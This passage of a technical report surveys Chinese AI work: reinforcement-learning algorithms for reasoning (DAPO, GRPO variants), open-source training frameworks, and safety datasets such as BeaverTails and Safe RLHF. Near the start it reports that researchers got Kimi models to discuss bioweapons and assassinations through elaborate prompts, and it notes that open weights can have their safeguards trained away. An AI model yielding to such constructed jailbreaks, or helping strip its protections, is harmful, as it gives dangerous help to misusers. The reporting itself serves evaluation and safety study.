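| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 was less capable than the American models, but its safeguards did not block requests to develop exploits or carry out attacks. It completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. The institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test does not compare how often each side's public products refuse. Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes also did not name the American models, which makes the comparison hard to repeat.

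Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, found in July 2026 that elaborate instructions could get Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to discuss biological weapons and assassinations. It did not establish whether the information would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Cumhuriyet's *Yapay zekada 'güvenlik skandalı'* reports that Mindgard says it wrote to Moonshot on 27 July and again about a week later, but heard back only after the BBC asked Moonshot for comment.

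Moonshot replied that its internal evaluations showed a high refusal rate for such requests. Both accounts can be true, because a model may refuse a plain request and still comply with a carefully constructed one. DeepSeek acknowledges the same weakness in R1 and adds that the model's reasoning ability can make a dangerous plan more practical. It advises companies that run R1 to build a filter like its own, but someone who downloads the weights for misuse can leave out the filter or remove the model's built-in protections with further training.

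## Tests of reinforcement learning algorithms for reasoning

After R1, other developers tried GRPO for themselves and often got weaker results. Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University used it to train Qwen2.5-32B and reached only 30 percent on the 2024 AIME, although DeepSeek had reported 47 percent from the same base model. They blamed faults in the algorithm and in the usual way of running it. By July 2025, teams in China and Singapore had published five alternatives:

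| Method | Developer | Model in the main comparison | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO (March) | ByteDance and Tsinghua University | Qwen2.5-32B | New rules for clipping, sampling, averaging and long answers |
| Dr. GRPO (March) | Sea AI Lab in Singapore and two universities there | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Removes two divisions |
| VAPO (April) | ByteDance | Qwen2.5-32B | Brings back the value network |
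| CISPO (June) | MiniMax | Qwen2.5-32B | Limits a token's weight instead of dropping the token |
| GSPO (July) | Alibaba's Qwen team | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Uses one probability ratio per answer |

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, started from plain GRPO and added their changes one at a time:

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
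| + higher upper clip | 38 |
| + gradual penalty for long answers | 41 |
| + averaging over tokens | 42 |
| + replacing questions with uniform results | 50 |

Because the team tested each change only on top of the earlier ones, a different order might have given different gains.

### Rare words and the clip

Under GRPO's usual clip of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 1 percent can rise to only about 1.2 percent on one batch. For a token at 90 percent, the limit would be 108 percent, so the clip doesn't restrict its increase. Likely tokens can therefore become nearly certain while unlikely ones gain very little. In ByteDance's early runs, some groups of answers became almost identical.

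DAPO sets separate limits for rises and falls:

$$\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\;1-\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}},\;1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}),$$

with $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{low}}$ at 0.2 and $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}}$ at 0.28. The difference looks small but compounds. If ten batches in a row favor the 1-percent token, it can reach about 6 percent under the old limit and 12 percent under the new one. The team left the lower limit alone, because loosening it would let training push rare tokens to zero.

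MiniMax had the same problem with its reasoning model, M1. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Recheck" and "Wait" often mark points where the reasoning can change direction, and the base model gave them low probabilities. The first update on a batch pushed these words past the limit, so they did not contribute to the later updates. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch and found DAPO's higher limit less effective. ByteDance also made 16, so the difference may be due to M1's unusual architecture. MiniMax found the problem especially pronounced with that architecture.

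MiniMax's answer, CISPO, clips the ratio and then uses it as a fixed weight. Training maximizes the expected value of

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i |y_i|}\sum_i\sum_t \mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_{i,t},\,1+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{high}})\big)\,A_i\,\log\pi(y_{i,t}),$$

where sg means that training treats the weight as a constant. Suppose "Wait" has gone from 1 to 2 percent in a correct answer, so its ratio is 2. With DAPO's limit of 1.28, the token has no further effect. With CISPO and a limit of, say, 1.5, it still gets a push with a weight of 1.5. The limit makes the update slightly biased, but no token drops out. On Qwen2.5-32B and ByteDance's training questions, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME score in half as many steps.

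### Questions and answers that mislead training

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a question when all its answers are right, and this happens more often as the model improves. A model that solves a question 95 percent of the time will get all 16 attempts right in 44 percent of cases. DAPO's dynamic sampling discards these questions, along with those whose answers are all wrong, and draws new ones until the batch is full. This raised the score from 42 to 50 percent, the largest gain in the series. The model writes more answers per update, but the team reports little change in total training time because the model needed fewer updates.

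Training sets a maximum answer length, and an answer that reaches it normally counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was sound. Leaving these answers out of training raised the score from 30 to 36 percent. ByteDance then added a penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to −1 at 20,480. A correct answer normally earns 1, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5.

### Two divisions in the formula

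GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this favors long wrong answers over short ones. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 1,000 tokens and the other has 10,000, each token gets a push of −0.00058 in the short answer and only −0.000058 in the long one. Among correct answers, the division favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger positive push.

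DAPO divides by the total number of tokens in all the answers to a question, so every token in the group counts equally. This added only one point on the AIME, but the team kept it because it made training more stable. Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right", instead divides by a constant, such as the maximum length.

In Liu and colleagues' test, a model trained with GRPO kept writing longer answers after its rewards had nearly stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, the length levelled off and wrong answers became much shorter, while accuracy stayed about the same. Some of the growth in R1-Zero's answers, which DeepSeek had attributed to the model learning to think for longer, may have come from GRPO's formula. The bias is older than GRPO, since the team found it in all five open-source PPO implementations it checked.

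The other division, by the standard deviation, gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves. *What Broke & Why* says it makes GRPO give these questions the most weight, but this overstates the effect. For a question with four correct answers out of eight, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 8 with the division and 4 without it. For a question with one correct answer out of eight, they add up to 5.3 with it and 1.75 without it. The division therefore raises the second question's influence only from 44 to 66 percent of the first's.

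Whether GRPO's uneven weighting of easy and hard questions is a fault depends on the developer's aim. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a result that, with large groups and ignoring clipping, GRPO maximizes $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. A small increase in $p$ raises this objective about five times as much on a question the model solves 1 percent of the time as on one it solves half the time. A developer who wants progress on hard questions might welcome that, although the objective also favors gains on questions the model already solves almost every time.

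*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that removing both divisions changes the size of the updates as well as their balance. A difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO could therefore come partly from different step sizes, unless the optimizer or learning rate compensates.

### The case for a value network

Without a value network, GRPO can't distinguish good steps in an answer from bad ones. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that using a value network can ultimately achieve better results than using a group average. Moonshot had argued against value networks because they would penalize useful detours.

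In ByteDance's test, a model trained with ordinary PPO scored only 5 percent on the AIME. It stopped reasoning and gave short answers. One cause was the value network's starting point. Developers often start this network from a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and gives incomplete ones low scores. VAPO therefore trains the value network for 50 steps before updating the language model.

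The other cause was the distance between the reward and the early tokens. PPO usually mixes the final reward with the value network's own estimates, and a setting called $\lambda$ controls the mixture. At the common value of 0.95, the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. VAPO trains the value network with $\lambda$ at 1, so the reward does not fade. For the language model, it adjusts $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of the answer:

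$$\lambda = 1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

For a 10,000-token answer, $\lambda$ is 0.998, so the reward still has a weight of about 0.14 for a token 1,000 places before the end.

VAPO reached 60 percent on the AIME, with similar results in three runs. The team then removed one part at a time:

| VAPO without | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| Early training of the value network | 11 |
| Separate $\lambda$ for the two networks | 33 |
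| $\lambda$ adjusted to length | 45 |
| DAPO's higher clip | 46 |
| Averaging over tokens | 53 |
| Extra imitation of correct answers | 54 |
| Several answers per question | 55 |
| Nothing removed | 60 |

The points lost by removing each part of VAPO separately add up to 123, although VAPO beat ordinary PPO by only 55. The parts depend on one another, so none of these numbers measures what a part contributes alone. Adding the higher clip raised the score by 2 points in DAPO's series, while removing it from VAPO lowered the score by 14.

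*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) questions whether a value network can accurately estimate progress through long symbolic reasoning. The paper's objection is theoretical and does not dispute VAPO's results. ByteDance has since used VAPO to train large mixture-of-experts models.

### One ratio for a whole answer

Alibaba had trouble training mixture-of-experts models with GRPO because, after a single update, the model may send the same token to different experts, which can change the token's probability sharply. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10 percent of the experts active for an answer changed with each update of Qwen3-30B-A3B. These changes made GRPO's token probability ratios swing so much that training could collapse, and going back to an earlier checkpoint did not fix the problem.

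Alibaba's first remedy was to record which experts the old model had used and force the new one to use them too. This took extra memory and communication between machines. GSPO instead calculates one ratio for the entire answer:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}.$$

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If an answer has 1,000 tokens, each with a ratio of 1.001, the product of the ratios is about 2.72, meaning the whole answer has become about 2.72 times as likely. With 10,000 tokens, the product would be about 22,000. The geometric mean is 1.001 in both cases, so the same clipping range can be used for answers of any length.

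That clip has to be very tight. In Alibaba's experiment the upper limit was 1.0004, so GSPO would exclude the whole example answer from the update if it were correct. GSPO clipped roughly a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO but learned faster, which Alibaba took as a sign that GRPO's token-level signal is noisy. The comparison was reasonably fair, since GRPO ran with tuned limits and the recorded experts.

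*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) objects that GSPO's single ratio hides differences between tokens and that tight limits may slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) similarly criticizes GSPO for treating a long chain of reasoning as one unit, although GRPO doesn't identify the important steps either.

An outside experiment suggests that GSPO's effect comes mostly from its clip. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same kind of Qwen3 model with and without GSPO's ratio as a weight, keeping the clip in both cases, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. This is plausible because most answers that pass such a tight clip have ratios very close to 1, so multiplying by them changes little.

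### Why the scores are hard to compare

These papers were not designed to rank the algorithms, although VAPO's 60 percent and DAPO's 50 percent may look like a ranking. VAPO tested its own method and compared the result with scores that ByteDance and DeepSeek had already published. GSPO used a different model, which had already gone through SFT. Training steps are also a poor measure of compute, since a DAPO step can require generating many more answers than a GRPO step.

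The AIME also has only 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. ByteDance averaged 32 attempts at every question, which reduces the standard error from random variation in the model's answers to at most 1.6 points, so the one-point gain from averaging over tokens could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to 43.3 percent in 27 hours on eight processors, but they gave it only one attempt per question, so the score represents 13 correct answers.

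### Meta's comparison

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared several methods under the same conditions. The project, led from Meta, used more than 400,000 processor-hours. Most tests trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and measured it on 1,000 questions kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The team fitted a curve to every run:

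$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$R$ is the success rate after an amount of computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the estimated ceiling, $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half of the eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. A method can improve the success rate quickly and still have a low ceiling, which would not show up in a short test.

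In the first tests, which used up to about 4,000 processor-hours, CISPO and GSPO had much higher estimated ceilings than DAPO. CISPO did slightly better than GSPO late in training and was less sensitive than DAPO to its clip setting. Dividing by the standard deviation, the second practice criticized in the Dr. GRPO paper, made little difference. One of the biggest improvements came from an engineering fix by MiniMax, which was to calculate the model's last layer with more precise numbers. This reduced the mismatch between the programs that generate answers and those that train on them, and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

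The team then combined the best choices in a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 processor-hours. Returning to DAPO's loss now slowed learning but left the ceiling unchanged within an error margin of 0.02. Most other choices also affected speed more than the ceiling. Allowing longer answers raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, and a larger mixture-of-experts model reached 0.71. Once a recipe is stable, answer length and model size may matter more than the choice among these algorithms.

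The comparison was arguably unfair to DAPO. Khatri and colleagues left out dynamic sampling because they expected it to act like a larger batch, but it had brought the largest gain in ByteDance's own series of experiments. They did not test VAPO. They also mention an earlier comparison on Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, in which a simpler method called LitePPO beat both GRPO and DAPO.

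*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the curves, with mixed results. It finds that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more computation than most projects have available. Forecasts were reliable in mathematics up to about twice the computation used for the fit, but less accurate in coding and planning. A ceiling estimated from a short run is therefore uncertain, and the longer ScaleRL runs are better evidence than the first tests.

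### Old ability or new

All five teams tested their methods on Qwen models. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 base models are unusual in readily answering questions without a template that formats the text as a conversation. On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1 percent when given only the question but 7.9 percent with R1's template. Reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40 percent in either case. The gain was therefore about 32 points with the template and 7 without it, and much of the larger gain came from reversing the drop that the template had caused.

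Researchers in the United States reported in 2025 that even random rewards, which contain no information about which answers are right, could greatly improve Qwen2.5-Math's test scores, while Llama models gained little. Clipping in GRPO may explain part of the effect. It restrains rare tokens more than common ones, so it can strengthen the model's existing behaviors, which raises scores if those behaviors suit mathematics.

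Another explanation is that Qwen2.5's training data included the test problems. Researchers in China found that the model could complete some published problems from their opening words. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have memorized, only training with correct rewards steadily improved its results. The 2024 AIME, the main test for DAPO, VAPO and CISPO, took place months before Alibaba released Qwen2.5.

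These findings weaken claims about how much reasoning the training taught, but they matter less for comparisons between algorithms that start from the same weights. Memorization also does not fully explain DAPO's result, because the model started near zero on the AIME and plain GRPO reached only 30 percent with the same model.

A separate Tsinghua group challenged the idea that reinforcement learning adds new abilities. The trained models did better than their base models when given one attempt per question, but the base models caught up and often solved more questions when given a very large number of attempts. The group concluded that training mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, as DeepSeek had suspected of its mathematics model in 2024.

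There are two main replies. The first is that a model with hundreds of attempts at a test question can reach the right number through bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. The second is that the training was too short or too narrow. ProRL, a project at Nvidia, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 processor-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies that the base model lacked.

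Yu and colleagues likewise describe new habits in DAPO's model, which rarely checked its work at first and later did so often. But the model may already have had such habits before training and shown them only rarely. Liu and colleagues found "Aha" and "wait" in answers from DeepSeek-V3's base model before any reinforcement learning. They also found that R1-Zero's answers were not necessarily more accurate when they contained such reflection. Even if reinforcement learning only makes rare correct answers common, that is a large improvement for someone who asks a question once.

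### Use outside China

Meta's ScaleRL recipe is good evidence of Chinese developers' influence. It uses MiniMax's CISPO and, like MiniMax, computes the model's last layer at higher precision. It also averages the loss over tokens as DAPO does. Khatri and colleagues credit Zhipu and Alibaba with its method for stopping overlong reasoning, which is to insert an instruction to answer. They also included DAPO's clipping in their baseline because so many developers already used it by default.

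Other Western developers made similar choices. The French company Mistral trained Magistral using a length penalty like DAPO's and, as DAPO does, omitted GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model. Nvidia's ProRL builds on GRPO and takes the separate clip limits and dynamic sampling from DAPO. The Allen Institute for AI combined parts of DAPO and Dr. GRPO to train Olmo 3. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* now explains CISPO alongside PPO and GRPO.

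Developers may have adopted DAPO partly because they could start from a working system instead of reconstructing one from a paper. ByteDance and Tsinghua published the training code, which was built on the open-source framework verl, along with 17,000 mathematics problems rewritten so that every answer is a whole number.

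## Open-source software for reinforcement learning

The code that ByteDance and Tsinghua released with DAPO runs on verl, a framework for reinforcement learning on many processors at once. Such a framework assigns jobs to processors, moves weights and answers between them, and connects existing programs for generating text with existing ones for training. Developers in China have published several such frameworks since 2024, including OpenRLHF, verl, AReaL, ROLL and slime. Anyone can read and run the code to check how these frameworks work, although the companies may use private versions for their own products.

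### Three jobs with different memory needs

*HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind verl, divides a step of PPO into three stages. First, the model generates answers to a batch of prompts. Then the reward model, the value network and the frozen reference copy each process the finished answers once. Finally, training updates the model and the value network.

A network that only reads answers needs little more memory than its weights take up, but training a network needs several times as much. In the number formats that Sheng and colleagues used, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 gigabytes to read answers and at least 98 to train, more than one of their 80-gigabyte processors can hold. Developers therefore split a model into many pieces to train it.

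Generation works better when the model is split into fewer pieces. The model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processors spend more time reading from memory than calculating. With eight processors, making four copies of the model, each split in two, and having each copy write different answers can be faster than splitting one copy across all eight. In a test on 16 processors, splitting a 7-billion-parameter model into two pieces instead of eight cut generation time by 60 percent. A framework has to switch between the training and generation layouts at every step, or keep separate processors for each.

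Answers also differ greatly in length. In a presentation of AReaL, Fu, Gao and colleagues give the example of a batch in which most answers take ten minutes and one takes two hours. With four processors and one answer on each, the timeline looks like this:

| Time | Processors 1, 2 and 3 | Processor 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 minutes | Write short answers | Writes the long answer |
| 10 to 120 minutes | Idle | Writes the long answer |
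| From 120 minutes | Update the model | Updates the model |

Over the two hours, the processors are idle for 69 percent of their combined time. If the first three started new ten-minute answers as soon as they were free, they could generate 36 answers instead of 3. Real processors generate many answers at once, but the update still has to wait for the last answer to finish. Adding more processors hardly helps, because the long answer is still generated one token at a time.

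### OpenRLHF and verl

Earlier frameworks, such as Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, put all four networks on the same processors, which left little memory for generating many answers at once. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gave each network its own processors. It coordinates the networks with Ray, a program that distributes jobs across machines. A fast generation program called vLLM generates the answers, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed handles the training. After each update, OpenRLHF copies the new weights to vLLM.

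In a test with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this reduced generation time for 1,024 prompts from 3,473 to 2,253 seconds, and the time spent moving weights from 1,158 to 112 seconds. However, the framework stores the model's weights twice, and the processors for the other networks are idle while the model generates text.

The University of Hong Kong and ByteDance developed verl to make such arrangements easier to change. In earlier frameworks, every processor ran a program that mixed the calculations for one network with instructions for exchanging data with the others. Researchers had to rewrite several of these programs to try a new algorithm. In verl, one controller sets the order of the jobs and directs the exchange of data between networks, while separate programs handle the calculations within each network. PPO takes eight lines of code on the controller, and adding a network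 that scores safety separately from helpfulness takes five more.

verl can use the same processors to train the model and generate answers, so it needs an efficient way to rearrange the weights between the two tasks. Suppose that four processors each hold a quarter of the model for training, and that generation needs two copies, each split between two processors. An ordinary arrangement gives the second processor the second half of the model, although its quarter belongs to the first half. It has to fetch the whole second half and also keep its old quarter for the next update. Sheng and colleagues assign the halves so that each processor's half includes the quarter it already holds, which means it fetches only one more quarter and stores nothing twice. With 70-billion-parameter models, this shortened the switch between training and generation by up to 89 percent.

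Their tests also show that the best layout depends on the number of processors. With 16 to 64, putting all the networks on the same processors was fastest. With 128 processors and 13-billion-parameter models, OpenRLHF's approach of separating them was better.

### Training without waiting

Even a good layout leaves processors idle if every update has to wait for the longest answer. Moonshot and Baidu reduced the wait by spreading long answers over several rounds. *AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), from Tsinghua University, Ant Group and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, removed the wait. It uses three-quarters of the processors only for generation and the rest only for training. The training processors update the model whenever enough finished answers have arrived. The generation processors then pause, load the new weights and continue their unfinished answers, so one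 answer may contain parts written by several versions of the model.

Alibaba's ROLL built on verl's central controller. *Reinforcement Learning Optimization for Large-Scale Learning* (2025) reports that Alibaba used it to train an in-house model with over 200 billion parameters on thousands of processors for about two weeks without interruption. An extension, ROLL Flash, added asynchronous training, in which generation and updates run at the same time, and sends each answer to the next free processor. As Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Part II*, many frameworks generated all the answers to a question on one processor. In a test with 64 questions and 16 answers to each, spreading the answers across processors reduced generation time from 149 to 81 seconds.

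Zhipu's slime connects only two large programs, Nvidia's Megatron for training and SGLang for generation. Developers can run the two on shared or separate processors and train synchronously or asynchronously. They can also write their own code for producing training examples, such as code that lets the model use tools. LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, wrote in its announcement *slime* (2025) that this flexibility should spare developers from maintaining a different framework for each kind of task.

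### The reported speed-ups

The developers of each framework measured its speed themselves:

| Framework | Reported speed-up | Compared with | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | 1.8 to 2.5 times | DeepSpeed-Chat, tuned by OpenRLHF's developers | 16 or 32 Nvidia A800 processors, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters |
| verl | 1.5 to 20.6 times | DeepSpeed-Chat, OpenRLHF and Nvidia's NeMo-Aligner | 8 to 128 Nvidia A100 processors, models of 7 to 70 billion parameters |
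| AReaL | Up to 2.8 times | AReaL's own synchronous version | 128 Nvidia H800 processors, a 1.5-billion-parameter model |
| ROLL Flash, mathematics | Up to 2.2 times | Ordinary synchronous training | 128 processors, an 8-billion-parameter model |
| ROLL Flash, agent tasks | 2.7 times on simulated household tasks, 1.8 times on software tasks | Synchronous training | Same number of processors as the baseline |

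The announcement of slime gives no speed-up over another framework.

verl's largest speed-up is over NeMo-Aligner, which lacked a standard feature for storing intermediate results during generation. With PPO, verl was on average 3.3 times as fast as OpenRLHF, and only 1.7 times as fast with 7-billion-parameter models on 128 processors. Sheng and colleagues also forced all answers to the same length, because some of the older frameworks might not handle varying lengths efficiently. That made the comparison fairer but removed the problem of waiting for a long answer, so these figures don't predict verl's advantage in training a reasoning model.

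AReaL's 2.8-fold speedup is relative to its own synchronous version, which took 41.0 hours, compared with 14.8 for the asynchronous version. Fu and colleagues estimated that verl would take 33.6 hours, which would make asynchronous AReaL about 2.3 times as fast as verl in this test. For a 32-billion-parameter model on 384 processors, it was only 1.5 times as fast.

### Answers from an outdated model

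Asynchronous training saves time but uses answers from older versions of the model. PPO's clip makes this a bigger problem because it keeps the new model close to the version that wrote the answer, which is outdated and probably worse. Suppose the old version gave a token in a good answer a probability of 10 percent, and the current model gives it 20 percent. With the usual limit of a 20 percent relative change, the clip stops encouraging increases beyond 12 percent, so the token no longer affects training.

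AReaL uses a variant called decoupled PPO, which separates the version that wrote the token, $\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}$, from the model just before the update, $\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}$. For each token it maximizes

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{behav}}}\min\big(uA,\;\mathrm{clip}(u,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A\big),\qquad u=\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{prox}}},$$

where $A$ is the advantage. The clip now starts from 20 percent, so the token can rise to 24. The factor in front is 2, which corrects for the fact that the older version chose this token half as often as the recent model would.

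AReaL also limits how outdated an answer may be, by holding back requests for new answers when generation gets too far ahead of training. To test both measures, Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different limits. These are its scores on the 2024 AIME:

| Maximum lag in training steps | Ordinary PPO (%) | Decoupled PPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | Not applicable |
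| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Decoupled PPO kept most of the performance with lags of up to eight steps, but the lag still had to be limited. The team ran each setting only once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. That may also explain why ordinary PPO did worse with a lag of four steps than with longer lags.

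Alibaba's results are more favorable to ordinary algorithms. Lu and colleagues found that GRPO without special corrections performed about as well as synchronous training, whether the maximum lag was 2 or 8. The Alibaba and AReaL teams used different models and algorithms, and they may have defined lag differently. ROLL measures lag in model versions, whereas each AReaL step contains several updates, so an answer four steps old may come from a much earlier model.

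Developers may not need a long lag. In one of Alibaba's tests, allowing a lag of one version made training 28 percent faster than synchronous training, and a lag of two made it 64 percent faster. Longer lags brought no further gain because, with a lag of two, the processors already no longer had to wait.

### Different probabilities from the same weights

Training can be slightly out of date even when the model has not been updated, because of the mismatch between generation and training programs that Baidu encountered with ERNIE 5.0. The two programs may add the same numbers in a different order, and rounding after each calculation then makes their results differ. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that answers nominally from the current model then effectively come from a different model than the one being trained.

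Developers can eliminate lag by waiting for every answer, but the mismatch remains. According to *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lag grows with each update, while the numerical difference between the programs stays about the same during training.

A common correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's effect on training by

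$$\min\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{train}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{infer}}},\,c\right).$$

If the generation program assigns a token a probability of 20 percent and the training program assigns it 10 percent, the token's weight in the update is halved. The cap $c$ prevents a token with an extreme ratio from dominating the update. The IcePop method that Baidu used leaves such tokens out.

This correction improves the update, but the two programs still differ. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes a "deployment gap", in which weights that work best in the training program may work less well in the one that serves users. The paper recommends that both programs use FP16, a number format with finer steps but a narrower range than the usual BF16.

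Another remedy is to make both programs calculate exactly the same way. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) did this for vLLM and a common training program, FSDP, and removed all differences in token probabilities on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Training on school arithmetic then progressed faster and reached higher rewards. The test used only four processors, so it does not show how well the method works for the largest models.

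### Who uses the software

Published models are the clearest evidence that developers use these frameworks. Fu and colleagues report that verl was used to train DeepScaleR and DeepCoder, two 2025 models from projects led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *GLM-5* confirm that Zhipu used slime for the GLM-4.5 model in 2025 and the GLM-5 model in 2026. The evidence for ROLL comes mainly from Alibaba, which reports using it to train a large in-house model but does not name the model.

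The frameworks also influenced one another. Among those who co-wrote OpenRLHF, Xibin Wu also co-wrote the verl paper, Weixun Wang co-wrote the ROLL Flash paper, and Zilin Zhu helped create slime. Zhu, Xie and Lv (2025) thank both OpenRLHF and verl in *slime*.

Some of this work has entered software used outside China. The developers of slime and AReaL designed a command for SGLang that stops generating unneeded answers and saves the unfinished text, and LMSYS lists it among the changes for reinforcement learning. LMSYS also thanks a team at the American chipmaker AMD for making slime run on AMD hardware. In June 2026, the vLLM project, which began at Berkeley, released vime, a framework that combines slime's training design with vLLM's generation software, according to vLLM's *Announcing vime* (2026). The Chinese frameworks in turn depend on American software such as Ray, DeepSpeed and Megatron.

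Use by leading Western companies is harder to establish. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes frameworks such as verl, OpenRLHF and slime as widely used in research and industry, but names no companies. SGLang's *post training integration* claims more than ten users among top companies and frontier laboratories in the United States and China, but doesn't name them, citing confidentiality. Even a full list wouldn't show which reinforcement learning framework each one uses, because SGLang works with many. The American company Nous Research includes a guide to slime in the documentation for its agent software, but this doesn't show that it trained a model with slime.

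Stars on GitHub, the site where developers publish the code, are an even weaker measure of use, since a user can star a project with one click and never run it. SourcePulse's *slime by THUDM* lists 8,611 stars for slime and HubLens' *THUDM slime* lists 5,543, probably because the counts date from different times. Download counts can overstate use, because an automated system may download the same package hundreds of times. They can also understate it, because a company that keeps an internal copy may download the package once and use it on thousands of processors.

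## Academic safety research and Chinese-language values datasets

Companies publish little of their safety training data, but Chinese universities and research institutes have released a good deal of their own. Their datasets come with labels and annotation guides, so outsiders can see what Chinese researchers count as a safe answer, including on politics.

### Separate labels for helpful and harmless

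Zhipu's annotators judged helpfulness and safety in a single choice. A group at Peking University separated the two in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an English dataset built from questions written to provoke harmful answers. For the first release, Alpaca-7B, a chat model from Stanford University, wrote several answers to each question. About 70 annotators then checked each question-answer pair against 14 kinds of harm, and ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness.

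The larger release has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 different question-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons for each ranking. Annotators agreed 82 percent of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 61 to 62 percent of the time on the rankings. The researchers rejected every batch of labels in the first two weeks, partly because they and the annotators disagreed about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control.

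One of the 14 categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", with comments on the US president and the Chinese government as examples. The annotation guide calls for a neutral answer that presents both sides. The guide is less neutral about demonstrations, listing encouragement to take part in them under violence and incitement, alongside arson and street shootings. A model trained on these labels may learn to treat such encouragement as a form of violence or incitement.

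### A reward with a limit

The same group used such data in a new training method. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a separate cost model $C$ on the harmlessness rankings. An ordinary reward model learns only the gap between two scores, but a limit needs a fixed zero point. The cost model therefore also learns from the safety labels, which push its scores above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. Training then aims for

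$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C=\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0,$$

where $d$ sets how strict the limit is. In the first round $d$ was 0. In the second and third it was 3, so the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

To enforce the limit, the method turns it into a penalty. In simplified form, PPO trains on $R-\lambda C$, and the multiplier $\lambda$ changes as training goes on:

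$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C.$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.04, as at the start of the third round. If the average cost is −1, the model is 2 over the limit and $\lambda$ rises to about 1.08. If the average cost is −5, $\lambda$ falls to about 0.92.

A larger multiplier can reverse the ranking of two answers. Suppose a detailed answer about how to become a serial killer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, while a refusal has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. With the multiplier $\lambda$ at 0.1, the detailed answer scores 3.7 and the refusal 1.4. With $\lambda$ at 1, the detailed answer scores 1 and the refusal 5. The penalty grows while the model breaks the limit and shrinks once the model is safely inside it.

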